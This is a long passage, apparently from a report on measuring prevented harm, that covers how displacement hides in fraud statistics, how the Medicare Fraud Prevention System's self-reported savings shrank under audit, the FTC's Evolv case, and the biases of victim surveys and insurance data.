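Counting cases also hides malign displacement. If each card fraud costs £200 and each transfer fraud £2,000, the bank's customers saved £6,000 on cards and lost an extra £20,000 on transfers. The quotient is −3.3 when calculated in pounds, compared with −0.33 when calculated in cases.

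### Choosing a neighbour without a map

For burglary, the neighbouring area checked for displacement is usually a ring of streets. Guerette gives three conditions for choosing this area, which also apply when it isn't a physical place: there must be a logical reason to expect attackers to move there, it must be similar in size to the defended area, and no other measure should be affecting it.

Online, the reason to expect attackers to move to a particular target or method is usually that they can reuse something they already have. A thief who can no longer make fake cards from stolen card numbers can use the same numbers to shop online. A gang that knows how to impersonate a bank by email can do so by text message. Bug hunters can apply their skills to other firms' code when their usual target becomes harder. An evaluator should name the targets and methods attackers are likely to switch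 to before seeing the results, since some kind of fraud is always rising somewhere and could be mistaken for displacement.

Displacement is harder to detect in a large neighbour. Ten extra frauds would stand out in a channel that had 100 but not in a national total of 100,000. Guerette suggests using more than one neighbour, perhaps a small one and a larger one.

A rising share alone does not prove displacement. Tseloni and colleagues found that the relative risk of burglary grew for homes without security. Burglars may have turned to these homes, but the ratio would also rise if these homes' own risk stayed the same and the average fell. Similarly, if small banks' share of all fraud rises after large banks install AI, the evaluator has to check whether the small banks' own losses rose.

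The control is the hardest choice because it should be something the displaced attackers cannot reach, and few things online qualify. One option is a type of loss they do not cause, such as fraud by a bank's own customers. Another is a country whose language or payment system keeps them out.

### Card fraud after the chip

The switch from magnetic stripes to chips on payment cards is the clearest digital case of displacement, because chips blocked one method of fraud, copying the card, and left others open. British shops switched between 2004 and 2006. APACS, then the British payments industry's trade body, published these losses in *Fraud: The Facts 2009*.

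| British card fraud, £ million | 2004 | 2006 | 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit cards | 130 | 99 | 170 |
| Lost and stolen cards | 115 | 69 | 54 |
| Online, phone and mail purchases | 151 | 213 | 328 |
| All card fraud | 505 | 427 | 610 |
| Part of the total that took place abroad | 93 | 117 | 230 |

An evaluation that ended in 2006 would have reported a success, but by 2008 total losses were a fifth higher than before the change. Fraud had moved to purchases in which nobody inspects the card, and to countries whose shops and cash machines had no chip readers, where thieves could still use a copy of a British card's stripe. Counterfeit losses then fell steeply, to £36 million in 2011, as more countries adopted chips and banks improved their detection.

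It is uncertain how much of the rise in online fraud was displacement. APACS pointed out that losses on remote purchases rose by 350% between 2000 and 2008, while the value of online shopping rose by more than 1,000%, from £3.5 billion to £41.2 billion. Remote purchase fraud would have grown even if cards had continued to rely on magnetic stripes.

The United States followed a decade later. From October 2015, a shop without a chip reader generally had to bear the cost of counterfeit fraud. According to the Federal Reserve's *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016* (2018), fraud on in-person card payments fell from $3.68 billion in 2015 to $2.91 billion in 2016, while fraud on remote card payments rose from $3.40 billion to $4.57 billion. If the whole rise in remote fraud is counted as displacement, the quotient is about −1.5, which would make the chip a failure. If remote fraud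 would have risen by 12% anyway as online sales grew, the quotient is about −1. The verdict on the first year depends on how much remote fraud would have risen without the change, which nobody knows.

### Scams after bank checks

Once stolen card details became harder to use, criminals had more reason to persuade account holders to send the money themselves. In 2020 the largest British banks began checking whether the name a customer enters matches the name on the receiving account. Losses to these authorised payment scams still rose from £421 million that year to £583 million in 2021, according to UK Finance, the successor to APACS. The pandemic moved much of life online in the same period, so it is hard to say what losses would have been without the check. In 2022 the payments regulator ordered about 400 more firms to introduce the check, partly because scammers had been turning to accounts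 at firms without it.

Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund most victims of authorised push payment scams, in which people are tricked into sending money. Refunds are capped at £85,000, and the sending and receiving banks each pay half. Cases fell by 20% in 2024 but losses fell by only 2%, to £451 million, so the average loss per case rose. Cases of remote card fraud rose by 22%. The refund rule was in force for only the last three months of that year, so it can explain little of these changes. It also does not cover payments sent abroad, so international transfers are the obvious place to look for displacement.

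### Communities that moved after bans

Abusers can move too, and researchers can sometimes track where they go. In *You Can't Stay Here* (2017), Chandrasekharan and colleagues studied what happened after the discussion site Reddit banned two hateful forums in 2015. They found that many of the forums' members left the site. Those who stayed cut their hate speech by at least 80%, and the forums they moved to on Reddit did not become noticeably more hateful. But the study covered only Reddit, and the members most attached to the banned forums may have been the ones who left.

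In *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (2021), Horta Ribeiro and colleagues studied two Reddit communities whose members set up their own websites after Reddit acted against them: r/The_Donald, for supporters of Donald Trump, and r/Incels, for men who resent their lack of sexual partners. Both communities shrank after the move, with fewer posts, active users and newcomers. However, signs of toxicity and radicalisation increased among r/The_Donald's users, and the researchers did not find the same pattern for r/Incels.

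Only part of the posting volume moved elsewhere. Whether the displacement was benign depends on how one weighs a large, milder forum against a small, angrier one, which post counts cannot settle. A platform that reported only its own figures would show the full reduction but none of the activity that moved.

### Defences that attackers cannot see

Displacement requires attackers to know which targets have protection. *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution* (Ayres and Levitt, 1998) studied Lojack, a small radio transmitter hidden in a car, which police can track after a theft. Owners recovered about 95% of stolen cars that had Lojack, compared with about 60% of others. Nothing on the outside of a car shows whether it has Lojack, so thieves can't pick out the cars without it.

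The economists compared American cities where Lojack became available at different times. In central cities, every three installations prevented about one car theft a year, and other crimes did not change much. Because stealing any car became riskier, most of the benefit went to people who had not bought Lojack, and less than a tenth went to buyers.

In Mexico, by contrast, Ford fitted Lojack transmitters to all new cars of certain models in some states, and thieves could learn which cars had them. Gonzalez-Navarro (2013), in *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft*, found that thefts of the protected cars fell by 48%, but thefts of the same models rose in nearby states where they had no transmitter.

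Many AI defences are hidden at first. A fraudster cannot see which bank scores payments with a good model, or which company's network has software watching for intruders. Other defences are visible from the start, such as login challenges, warning pages and checks of the payee's name. But even a hidden fraud filter becomes easier to detect with each payment it refuses. Criminals already test stolen cards with tiny purchases, and the same method shows them which banks have weak defences. A defence stays hidden longer if it delays its response, for example by flagging an account for later investigation instead of refusing the payment. Companies also reveal their defences by advertising them.

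Comparing protected and unprotected targets misses the deterrent effect of a hidden defence. If thieves can't tell which cars have Lojack, they steal protected and unprotected cars at the same rate, and a study that compares the two will find no reduction in theft. Ayres and Levitt detected the reduction only because they compared cities. Similarly, a study of an AI tool that fraudsters cannot detect may have to compare countries or payment systems rather than customers with and without the tool.

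### Did the crime drop itself move online?

The largest claim about displacement, suggested by several criminologists, is that crime has fallen since the 1990s because burglars and car thieves moved to the internet rather than giving up crime. Farrell and Birks (2018) rejected this in *Did cybercrime cause the crime drop?* In 1993, when property crime in England and Wales was at its peak, about 0.5% of people in Britain had used the internet. In the United States, where burglary had been falling for a decade, the share was 2%. Poorer households, where offending is more common, got access later than others.

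Farrell and Birks also doubt that online crimes are substitutes for offline ones. Joyriding teenagers did not have the skills for hacking, and it is hard to name an online crime that would replace a street robbery. The idea that thieves moved online also fails Farrell's phone theft test.

Australia fits the displacement theory better, because property crime there began falling only around 2001, when the internet was spreading. Farrell and Birks consider the match a coincidence, because the theory fails in Britain and America. Australian offenders most often attributed the fall to better security.

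In their reply, *What about cyberspace (and cybercrime alongside it)?*, Miró-Llinares and Moneva (2019) argue that video games and online leisure kept young people at home, and that opportunities for crime moved from the street to cyberspace. They do not argue that the same offenders switched from street crime to cybercrime. As evidence of a shift, they point to Britain, where cheque fraud declined while online banking fraud grew from 2007.

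Farrell and Birks (2020), in *Further rejection of the cybercrime hypothesis*, answered that people were writing fewer cheques, which would reduce cheque fraud whatever fraudsters did. Any switch in 2007 would also have come about 15 years too late to start the crime drop. They add that the online leisure theory probably also fails the phone theft and variable trajectories tests.

The timing settles the question for the 1990s but not for recent years, and Farrell and Birks themselves call a switch to internet-assisted fraud plausible. *Digital displacement of youth offending* (2022), a literature review, suggests that young people's offending may be moving online. In *Understanding Crime Trends in a Hybrid Society* (2025), Aebi, Miró-Llinares and Caneppele argue that cyberspace has reshaped crime while official statistics still miss much of it.

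In the cheque example, the opposite movements in the two national totals could mean that the same fraudsters switched, that old ones retired as new ones started, or that customers changed how they pay. Researchers could tell these explanations apart only by following offenders, through arrest records or the accounts and devices they reuse. Banks and platforms hold the account and device data, so they could trace displacement far better than the police could with burglars.

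## Reported savings and what auditors found

Most published figures for prevented harm come from the organisations that prevented it. They start with real records, usually a list of payments that a system refused, and convert them into a sum of money. The result depends heavily on how they do the conversion. In a hypothetical example, a bank's new AI filter blocks 1,000 card payments of £500 each in a month.

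| What the bank counts | Payments | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Every blocked payment, at face value | 1,000 | £500,000 |
| After removing repeat attempts at the same purchase | 700 | £350,000 |
| After removing genuine customers blocked by mistake | 500 | £250,000 |
| After removing fraud that the old rules would have stopped | 100 | £50,000 |

A press release would probably give the figure in the first row, which is ten times the filter's defensive uplift in the last row. The uplift is harder to work out. The bank can match repeat attempts by card and shop, but it learns about false alarms only when customers complain, and many just use another card. It also has to keep running the old rules in the background to know what they would have stopped. Even the £50,000 depends on the assumption that every thief would have got away with the full amount.

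The bank can also count the future losses it assumes it prevented. Suppose it closes ten accounts, each used by gangs to move £20,000 a month, and assumes they would have stayed in use for another year. That adds £2.4 million to its reported savings, nearly five times the face value of everything the filter blocked. The figure depends on how long the accounts would have gone undetected and whether the gangs opened new ones.

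### The British banks' £1.68 billion

UK Finance, the trade body for British banks, says in its *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) that the industry prevented £1.68 billion of unauthorised fraud in 2025, or 70p in every £1 that criminals attempted to steal. It also says that criminals stole £1.28 billion, but that total includes authorised payment scams, which the 70p figure leaves out. If £1.68 billion was 70% of attempted unauthorised fraud, about £720 million succeeded. The other £560 million or so of losses came from authorised scams, the kind of fraud that banks find hardest to recognise.

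UK Finance counts a case only when somebody loses money, so failed attempts appear only in the prevented total. If a thief fails to use a stolen card at five shops and succeeds at a sixth, UK Finance counts one case of fraud, and the prevented total includes all five refused payments if the bank values each one separately.

The total prevented rose by 11% in 2025, and so did the number of cases, so criminals may have tried more often. The share of attempts stopped is a better measure, but it can mislead too. If criminals use software to send thousands of clumsy attempts, most will fail, and the share will rise even if no bank has improved its defenses. In a foreword to the report, BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin, two firms that sell fraud detection, take the same figures to mean that prevention is outpacing the criminals.

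Some of the smaller totals are better supported. Under a scheme called the Banking Protocol, branch staff call the police when they think a customer is being defrauded, and UK Finance credits it with preventing £58.8 million of theft in 2025. In one case a couple had paid roofers £16,000 and came back to the branch because the roofers, who were waiting outside in their van, wanted another £15,000. Without the call the couple would almost certainly have paid, so £15,000 is a fair estimate of what it saved.

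The figures from the industry's police unit are harder to judge. The unit reports savings of £273 million for 2025, up from £64.9 million the year before. The 2025 figure is more than a quarter of the total it has reported since 2004. A few large cases or a change in how the unit values cases could explain the increase.

UK Finance uses its figures to argue that technology and telecoms companies should pay towards fraud prevention, since only banks have to refund victims. Showing that banks stop a lot of fraud and that a lot still gets through helps that argument.

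### Medicare's Fraud Prevention System

Auditors have examined the Fraud Prevention System, which has screened Medicare claims since June 2011, much more closely. The Small Business Jobs Act of 2010 gave the US health department $100 million to build predictive models to find improper claims before Medicare paid them. It also required the department's Office of Inspector General (HHS OIG) to certify the savings for each of the first three years.

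The system checks every claim to traditional Medicare, in which the government pays doctors, hospitals and suppliers directly. When it finds a suspicious billing pattern, it sends a lead to contractors, who visit offices, interview patients and read medical records. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, can then refuse claims, suspend payments, demand money back, revoke the provider's right to bill or refer the case to law enforcement. Any saving therefore depends on a good deal of human work after the software produces a lead.

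For the first year, CMS reported savings of about $115 million, or $3 for every dollar spent. In *The Department of Health and Human Services Has Implemented Predictive Analytics Technologies*, HHS OIG auditors found that the department had left out some amounts the law required, used inconsistent data and made some invalid assumptions. They could not determine how much these errors had distorted the result.

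For the second year, CMS and the auditors developed adjustment factors to convert "identified" savings, the full value of what the system had helped to find, into "adjusted" savings, the part that Medicare could reasonably expect to recover or avoid paying. CMS believed that nobody had attempted this for health care fraud before. The table combines second-year figures from CMS's *Fraud Prevention System Second Implementation Year* (2014) with third-year figures from HHS OIG's *The Fraud Prevention System Increased Recovery and Prevention of Improper Medicare Payments* (2015).

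| $ million | Year 2 identified | Year 2 adjusted | Year 3 identified | Year 3 adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims refused after review | 16.8 | 11.5 | 24.0 | 14.2 |
| Claims refused automatically | 1.6 | 1.2 | 7.5 | 5.1 |
| Payments suspended | 2.3 | 2.2 | 9.8 | 9.5 |
| Overpayments to be reclaimed | 35.6 | 5.8 | 134.8 | 20.8 |
| Cases referred to law enforcement | 73.2 | 4.3 | 142.3 | 8.4 |
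| Billing rights revoked | 81.2 | 29.2 | 135.6 | 75.2 |
| Total | 210.7 | 54.2 | 454.0 | 133.2 |

The savings counted from refused claims shrank because American providers often bill far more than Medicare pays. For individual doctors and similar practitioners, Medicare had historically paid 37 cents of each dollar billed. CMS then took off another 6.7% for refusals that providers would overturn on appeal.

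The reported savings from overpayments shrank much more under audit. Medicare's collectors had recovered only 18.5% of the money they were asked to reclaim, because fraudulent clinics tend to close and disappear when they receive a demand for repayment.

The steepest cut was to the estimates for criminal referrals. Only 11.8% of referred cases had ended in a conviction or a plea of guilty or no contest, and in those cases the courts had ordered offenders to pay 49.7% of the contractors' original estimates. Multiplying the two gives 5.9%, so a referral estimated at $1 million counted as $59,000. Even that may be too high, because offenders do not always pay what a court orders.

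The adjustments weakened the case for the system. In the second year, CMS advertised a return of more than $5 for each dollar spent, but the return based on adjusted savings was $1.34. In the third year, the return would have been $9.68 based on identified savings, but was $2.84 after adjustment.

Each year, HHS OIG certified the larger total as a reasonable estimate of what the system had identified and the smaller as a reasonable estimate of what Medicare would save. CMS was therefore accurate when it described the $210.7 million as certified by the inspector general.

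### Whether the adjusted figure measures uplift

One part of the adjusted calculation comes close to a counterfactual. When CMS bans a provider, it projects the payments that the provider would have gone on collecting. But some of the provider's patients really were ill, and Medicare still has to pay other providers to treat them. CMS therefore looked at earlier bans and subtracted the similar services that other providers billed for those patients afterward. For every $100 of projected billing by a banned provider, it counted $24 as saved for home-care agencies and $52 for doctors and other outpatient providers.

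This method also checks for displacement. If an accomplice takes over the same patients under another name, the new bills reduce the reported saving. It misses displacement when an owner starts a new company and bills for different patients.

The calculation doesn't exclude savings from fraud that CMS would have caught anyway. Its contractors already ran their own data analysis and followed up complaints and tips. In the third year, $47.4 million of the adjusted savings came from cases in which the system only contributed to an investigation. The auditors counted those savings in full because they saw no feasible way to divide them. In one such case, the system added two suspects to an existing investigation and was credited with all $16 million of identified savings. Without the contributed cases, the adjusted savings fall to $85.8 million and the return to $1.83 per dollar. Some of those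 cases would probably have come to light later through other leads.

The law also called for a comparison of the system's return with that of other methods. The department made no comparison for the third year and said that similar programmes were hard to identify, but CMS's second-year report contains a rough one. Among home-care agencies in Florida, the system's leads produced $26.5 million in potential savings, while investigators in CMS's Miami field office, using their own method of finding leads, produced $292.5 million. These figures show that investigators could find substantial potential savings without the software. They do not prove that the field office was better, because neither figure is adjusted, CMS did not compare the costs, and the two teams were pursuing different agencies.

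A contractor who spends a day on one of the system's leads cannot spend it on a tip from the telephone hotline. The system's uplift is therefore the value of its leads minus the value of the leads that investigators dropped to follow them, but nobody recorded the dropped leads.

### Savings that nobody could trace

The contractors decided which savings to attribute to the system, and did so generously. Over the second and third years they reported $885 million. According to HHS OIG's *The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services Could Improve Performance Measures* (2017), the auditors refused to certify $221 million of that, about a quarter, because the system's leads had not contributed to the actions behind those savings. In one case a contractor had built an investigation from its own analysis and was already acting on it when an analyst noticed that the system had flagged the same provider.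 The contractor still credited the system with $981,000 in savings.

CMS encouraged this by telling contractors, in a June 2014 letter, to credit the system with all the savings from any investigation that its information had "corroborated, augmented, or expedited". Some contractors told the auditors that nobody had asked them to correct the rejected amounts, so CMS later used the inflated figures in judging how well its models worked.

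The same audit found that CMS could not trace savings to individual models because it had not built the system to do so. At the end of 2015 there were 89 models. Thirty applied fixed rules, 46 looked for unusual billing, nine made predictions from past frauds, and four mapped links between suspects. Nobody could determine how much of the $133.2 million came from the nine models that were predictive in the strict sense. To decide which models to keep, CMS looked at how often contractors judged a model's leads suspicious, although many suspicious leads never resulted in action.

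In March 2017, CMS launched a new version designed to trace each action back to the model that prompted it. But the agency's headline savings figure kept growing as before. For 2015, it reported $654.8 million in identified savings and a return of nearly $11.50 per dollar spent.

A later HHS OIG audit, *The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services Could Improve Its Processes*, examined where the growth came from. Overpayments and criminal referrals made up 52% of identified savings in the second year, 61% in the third, and almost two-thirds between January 2015 and September 2016. Medicare had historically recovered only about a tenth of the savings identified in these two categories, the lowest share of any category.

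### The claims of 2025 and 2026

The law required certification only in the first three years. CMS's current claims have no equivalent check, though its methods have improved and other auditors have looked at parts of them.

CMS's *Medicare and Medicaid Integrity Programs for Fiscal Year (FY) 2024* (2025) puts that year's Medicare savings at $26.3 billion. An appendix explains how CMS values claims that its automatic checks refuse. If a provider submits the same claim repeatedly, CMS counts only the first refusal. It prices the claim at about what Medicare would have paid, without the patient's share, and subtracts any later payment for the same service. It waits 90 days after the end of the year for appeals and corrected claims.

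These rules remove most of the inflation in reported savings caused by face values and retries, though a claim resubmitted under a different billing code still counts twice. The rules also credit each refused claim to a single check, even when it fails several. This prevents double counting across checks, but the savings credited to a check do not measure what Medicare would lose by switching it off, because another check might refuse the same claims.

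The $26.3 billion covers far more than fraud. It includes bills that Medicare passed on to other insurers, audits of hospital accounts and penalties on private health plans. In CMS (2026), a May fact sheet, the agency reported that "program integrity savings" of this kind were $41.9 billion in fiscal 2025, or $22.30 for every dollar spent. About 68% was cost avoidance, meaning money that CMS calculates it did not have to pay. When the agency repeated the figure in August, it attributed the savings to "fraud prevention efforts".

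That August announcement, CMS (2026), made a direct claim for AI. CMS said it had stopped more than $1.6 billion in improper payments to laboratories since January 2025, and that the savings resulted from advanced analytics, including AI and machine learning. The sum has four parts:

- $732 million from banning 157 laboratories
- over $500 million in suspended payments
- more than $276 million in overpayments that CMS says it has recouped
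- $127 million from 85 referrals to law enforcement

Only the $276 million is money that CMS had already paid and then recovered. The $732 million depends on what the banned laboratories would have billed. The suspended payments are on hold during investigations, and some may still go to the laboratories. In the early years, nearly all suspended money returned to Medicare, but CMS now suspends far more. Its anti-fraud "war room" suspended $1.8 billion in payments to 249 providers in 2025, and CMS later banned 127 of them.

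The announcement gives no reason to credit AI with the whole sum. It also describes a laboratory that quickly changed its billing to get around the controls after CMS refused $1.2 million of its claims. CMS then suspended payments to the laboratory.

The best outside check so far is *Medicare* (2026), from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. It examines CMS's estimate that the agency prevented $11.9 billion in potentially fraudulent payments between fiscal 2022 and 2024. About $10.5 billion of this is a projection of what suspended or banned providers would have received. Refused claims and recovered overpayments account for $811 million, or 7% of the total. GAO judged the data reliable enough to describe, a lower standard than certifying them.

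CMS linked $2.06 billion of the total to the Fraud Prevention System. CMS records a link whenever the system's information contributed to the original lead, even if it made no material difference to the investigation, so the attribution problem that auditors found a decade earlier remains. The link also doesn't show that AI was responsible, because the system still combines machine learning with fixed rules and simple comparisons between providers.

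Around $7 billion came from bans in fiscal 2024 that had no link to the system, and most of that concerned one scheme. Fifteen suppliers allegedly billed Medicare more than $4 billion for urinary catheters that patients neither needed nor received. CMS says it suspended the payments in time to stop over 99% of them. It deserves credit for acting, but $4 billion is a poor estimate of what Medicare would otherwise have lost. Many of the private insurers that cover patients' share of Medicare bills had spotted the suppliers on their own, which suggests that CMS could have caught them by other means, though perhaps after paying out a good deal.

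Those insurers also bore a cost that CMS's total leaves out. CMS kept processing the suspended suppliers' claims as approved while it withheld its own money, and it did not warn the other insurers. Industry representatives told GAO that private plans may have paid the suppliers tens of millions of dollars. CMS began sharing its list of suspended providers in December 2025.

*Medicare payment operations and their role in identifying improper payments* (2026), from MedPAC, which advises Congress on Medicare, cites an official estimate, independent of these totals, of $56.7 billion in improper payments for fiscal 2025. The estimate includes underpayments and honest claims with missing paperwork, so it does not measure fraud. But in traditional Medicare it starts from a sample of claims, whether or not any software flagged them. The error rate there fell from 9.51% in 2017 to 7.66% in fiscal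 2024, and CMS says its efforts contributed, which is a more modest claim than the $26.3 billion figure and easier to test.

### The case for the larger number

Some of CMS's reasons for preferring identified savings are good. CMS argued that a target based on recoverable money would push contractors towards legitimate clinics that had made billing mistakes, since those clinics can pay. The worst offenders run false storefronts with no patients and move the money abroad, so an agency that wanted a high recovery rate would leave them alone.

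The objection is strong for overpayments and criminal referrals but weaker for the adjusted total, because 56% of that total in the third year came from banning providers, which requires no collection. HHS OIG also pointed out that a large gap between identified and adjusted savings is useful information. It may mean that a model flags fraudsters only after they have spent the money. A manager who looked only at identified savings would think such a model was succeeding.

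CMS also argued that the system deters fraud, which neither total includes. Billing for home care and medical equipment had fallen sharply around Miami. But federal task forces and policy changes had arrived at about the same time, and CMS admitted that it could not isolate the system's share of the decline. The deterrent effect could be large, and leaving it out makes the adjusted figure too low.

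The most practical defence of self-reported savings is that outside researchers cannot see refused claims or blocked payments. Investigators would also get less done if they had to record what each clue contributed. For everyday management, a rough total may be enough. If a bank's count is always four times too high, it still shows whether this month was better than last. Medicare's ratio was fairly steady at first. Identified savings were 3.9 times the adjusted figure in the second year and 3.4 times in the third, and both totals rose. After that, CMS relied mainly on identified savings in its reports, so readers could not tell whether the ratio had held.

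Outsiders cannot produce better savings figures because operators control the data, but operators could do so without sharing it. They could publish the adjusted figure beside the larger one, which HHS OIG said would give a more complete picture of the Medicare system's value. They could also record which source first flagged each case. To measure what a new model adds, they could keep the old rules running silently alongside it and count the frauds that only the model caught, or let a small random share of suspicious cases through, as in the holdout trials described in a later section.

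### What sellers have to prove

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising in the United States, requires private companies to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim about a product before they make it. A company that says tests prove its claim must have those tests. Under a 1984 policy statement, the amount of evidence required depends on the kind of claim and product, the harm if the claim is false, the benefit if it is true, the cost of getting proof and what experts in the field would expect.

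This rule requires the seller to show what would have happened without its product. A company that cannot do so can still describe what the product does, but it has no basis for saying how much crime the product prevented.

The FTC applied the standard to defensive AI in November 2024, in a case against Evolv Technologies. Evolv sells walk-through scanners to schools, hospitals and stadiums, and says they use AI to detect weapons. According to the FTC, Evolv misled customers by claiming that the scanners could detect weapons while ignoring harmless items such as keys and phones, and that they were faster and more accurate than metal detectors. The FTC said that in one school in 2022, a scanner missed a seven-inch knife that a student then used in a stabbing. When staff raised the sensitivity, false alarms became a problem.

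Evolv settled, so no court ruled on the claims. It paid no fine, but the settlement bars it from misrepresenting its scanners' accuracy, test results and use of AI, or how they compare with metal detectors. Some schools also gained the right to cancel their contracts.

These were claims about capability, which anyone can check by walking through a scanner with a knife. The comparison with metal detectors was a claim of uplift, since a school that turned Evolv down would probably have bought metal detectors instead. If Evolv had said that its scanners prevented a certain number of stabbings, the same rule would have applied, but the evidence would have been much harder to get. The rule also has gaps, because the FTC cannot bring such a case against a bank, which answers to banking regulators, or against a government agency such as CMS.

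## Victim surveys, insurance claims and other outside records

Outsiders can count the frauds that got through a bank's defenses, though they cannot check the bank's count of the payments it refused. Statistical offices, police forces and insurers keep records of digital harm, and most of them gain nothing if a particular tool looks good. Their records also measure outcomes, whereas an operator's savings figure is calculated from outputs. But each record can rise or fall for reasons unrelated to the amount of harm, including the use of a defensive tool.

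### Why criminologists use two counts

A crime enters police figures only if the victim notices it, somebody reports it and an officer records it under the right heading. A change at any of these steps changes the figures. Victim surveys instead ask a random sample of people what happened to them in the past year, so criminologists compare the two counts.

Changes to recording rules can substantially alter crime totals. In *Crime in England and Wales* (2026), the Office for National Statistics (ONS) reports that police recorded 88,282 robberies in the year to June 2026, 10% more than the year before. Robberies of individuals fell by 7%, while robberies of businesses rose by 67% to 31,089. In April 2025 the Home Office had clarified to police forces that a thief who steals from a shop and uses or threatens violence, even just to get away, has committed a robbery. ONS attributes the overall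 rise mainly to better recording. If a security firm had fitted cameras in shops that spring, comparing recorded robberies before and after would have made it look as if the cameras had sharply increased robbery.

Police effort also affects recorded crime figures. The ONS thinks recent rises in recorded shoplifting partly reflect officers encouraging shops to report every theft. In 2014 the statistics regulator withdrew its accreditation of police figures because the underlying data might not be reliable.

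Police records are sometimes better than surveys. So few people in the survey sample have been robbed that the robbery estimate swings from year to year, and ONS prefers police records for robbery and homicide. Surveys of serious cyberattacks have the same problem. Another record can sometimes help check a trend in police figures. Police recorded 6% fewer knife offences in the year to June 2026, and hospitals in England and Wales admitted 8% fewer people for assaults with sharp objects. Police recording rules don't affect hospital admissions, so the similar drop in admissions makes a real fall more believable.

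A company can only record the intrusions it notices, and software that detects intruders changes how many it notices. Suppose a company suffers ten intrusions a year and notices three. After buying an AI detector, it suffers eight and notices seven. Its recorded intrusions have more than doubled, although actual intrusions fell by a fifth.

### Fraud in Britain, by six counts

Fraud records differ from one another even more than robbery records do. The first four rows below cover the year to June 2026 and come from ONS. The last two cover the first half of 2026 and come from UK Finance, as reported in Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026).

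| Record | Count | Change on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Crime Survey for England and Wales | 4.5 million | +11% |
| Reports made directly to Report Fraud | 348,944 | +15% |
| Cases referred by Cifas | 405,990 | +8% |
| Reports referred by UK Finance | about 1 million | +79% |
| UK Finance, unauthorised fraud | 1.64 million | −17% |
| UK Finance, authorised payment scams | 138,345 | +25% |

The City of London Police launched Report Fraud, the national reporting service, in December 2025 to replace an older one. ONS warns that the new system has changed how offences are recorded, which accounts for part of the rise in reports. Cifas is a non-profit through which nearly 800 organisations share fraud cases.

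The 79% rise is the most misleading figure in the table. ONS attributes it mainly to greater engagement with UK Finance's member banks, whose own count of fraud cases rose by only 11% in 2025.

Police and bank records both miss frauds that the survey picks up. Victims made roughly one direct report to Report Fraud for every thirteen frauds in the survey. UK Finance counts defrauded cards and accounts, not people, and leaves out frauds without a loss. ONS estimated that about 3 million of the 4.2 million frauds in the year to March 2025 involved a loss, so a count like UK Finance's would miss more than a quarter of the survey's frauds. Victims got all their money back in 2.1 million cases.

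The survey leaves out businesses and people in care homes, and fewer than half of the households approached take part. It is also slow to show change. ONS bases the latest figures on interviews between July 2025 and June 2026 about the previous twelve months, so some of the frauds date from July 2024, and a sharp improvement in spring 2026 would barely show.

When a bank's fraud filter stops a payment, the case disappears from the bank's count, but the customer may still report it to a survey interviewer. An AI system that texts customers about suspicious payments may raise the survey's total because it alerts them to attempts they would have missed. A filter that works should therefore reduce the share of frauds reported in the survey that involve a loss, even if the total stays the same. Refunds should not count as prevention, since the criminal keeps the money.

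The choice of record can also affect what gets credit for a fall in fraud. Which?'s *Fraud losses hit £1.17bn for second year running* reports that UK Finance attributed the 20% fall in authorised scam cases in 2024 to better detection technology and more aware customers. Over much the same period, the survey's estimate for all fraud rose by 31%. Both figures can be right because authorised scams are a small share of fraud. Scam cases then rose by 25% in the first half of 2026, although the banks had not removed their technology, so anyone who credits detection with the earlier fall needs another explanation for the rise.

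### One answer in a thousand

Surveys measure the number of victims more accurately than total losses, because a few victims lose most of the money. Microsoft researchers Florêncio and Herley describe this problem in *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys*.

Suppose a polling firm asks 1,000 people in a country of 50 million about their losses to online fraud, so each answer stands for 50,000 people. Twenty people report losing £300 each, which makes £6,000 in the sample and £300 million nationally. One more person reports losing £20,000, which adds £1 billion and raises the national estimate to £1.3 billion. That person may be right, or may have typed an extra zero. If next year's sample has the same small losses but no large one, the estimate will fall by 77%, and a company that launched a fraud tool between the two surveys can take credit for the drop.

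A few mistaken answers can greatly inflate a survey's estimate of losses. In 2006 the FTC surveyed about 5,000 Americans on identity theft and discarded two answers as mistaken. Keeping them would have added $37.3 billion to its estimate of losses, roughly tripling it. Such errors do not cancel out, because nobody can report a loss below zero but there is no limit to how much someone can exaggerate.

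A large gap between the average and the median, the loss of the victim in the middle, is a warning sign. Among complaints with losses that the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) had referred to law enforcement, the average was $5,580 and the median $575. To turn such a gap into a measure of concentration, Florêncio and Herley use the Pareto distribution, a curve that economists fit to wealth. Under it, the richest fraction P of people hold a share W of the total:

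W = P^((α − 2)/(α − 1))

The lower α is, the more the total is concentrated at the top. For American household wealth, α is about 2.32, so the top 1% hold about 33% of the total (0.01^0.24). A curve with IC3's gap gives the top 1% of victims 78% of all losses. In a random sample of 1,000 victims, about ten people would account for most of the estimate.

When a crime is rare, people who were never victims can make up a large share of those who report a loss in a survey. Suppose 2% of people are victims and 1% of everyone else invents or misremembers a fraud. About a third of the reported victims would then be false, and a tool that halved real fraud would reduce reported fraud by only about a third.

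Enlarging a random sample improves the estimate of total losses only slowly. The American Survey of Consumer Finances instead adds 438 wealthy households to its main sample of 3,824, so that its estimates don't depend on a handful of rich respondents. A fraud survey could similarly add victims with large losses drawn from bank records. Until a survey does this, the number of victims and the median loss are more reliable measures of a tool's effect than total losses.

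### Insurance claims and share prices

Insurers avoid some of these errors because they check claims before paying and know how many customers they cover, including those that had no breach. Suppose 1,000 insured companies without a tool make 20 claims averaging £100,000, which is £2,000 per company. Another 1,000 with the tool make 10 claims averaging £150,000, or £1,500 per company. The average claim is 50% higher with the tool, but the cost per company is 25% lower. A study of breached companies alone, such as IBM's, would show only the increase.

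Claims data miss uninsured companies, losses below the deductible, and losses above the policy limit. Raising the deductible reduces the number of claims without preventing any attacks. Insurers may also offer better terms to companies that run security software, which creates selection bias. A good detector may increase the number of small claims by finding intrusions that would otherwise have gone unnoticed.

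Even verified losses may not have a stable average. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) examined data on losses between 2008 and 2020 from Advisen, a company that collects data for insurers. It found tails so heavy that the theoretical average is infinite. In practice, the average does not settle as losses accumulate, because eventually a loss is large enough to shift it. A policy limit gives the insurer a finite average because the customer bears any loss above the limit.

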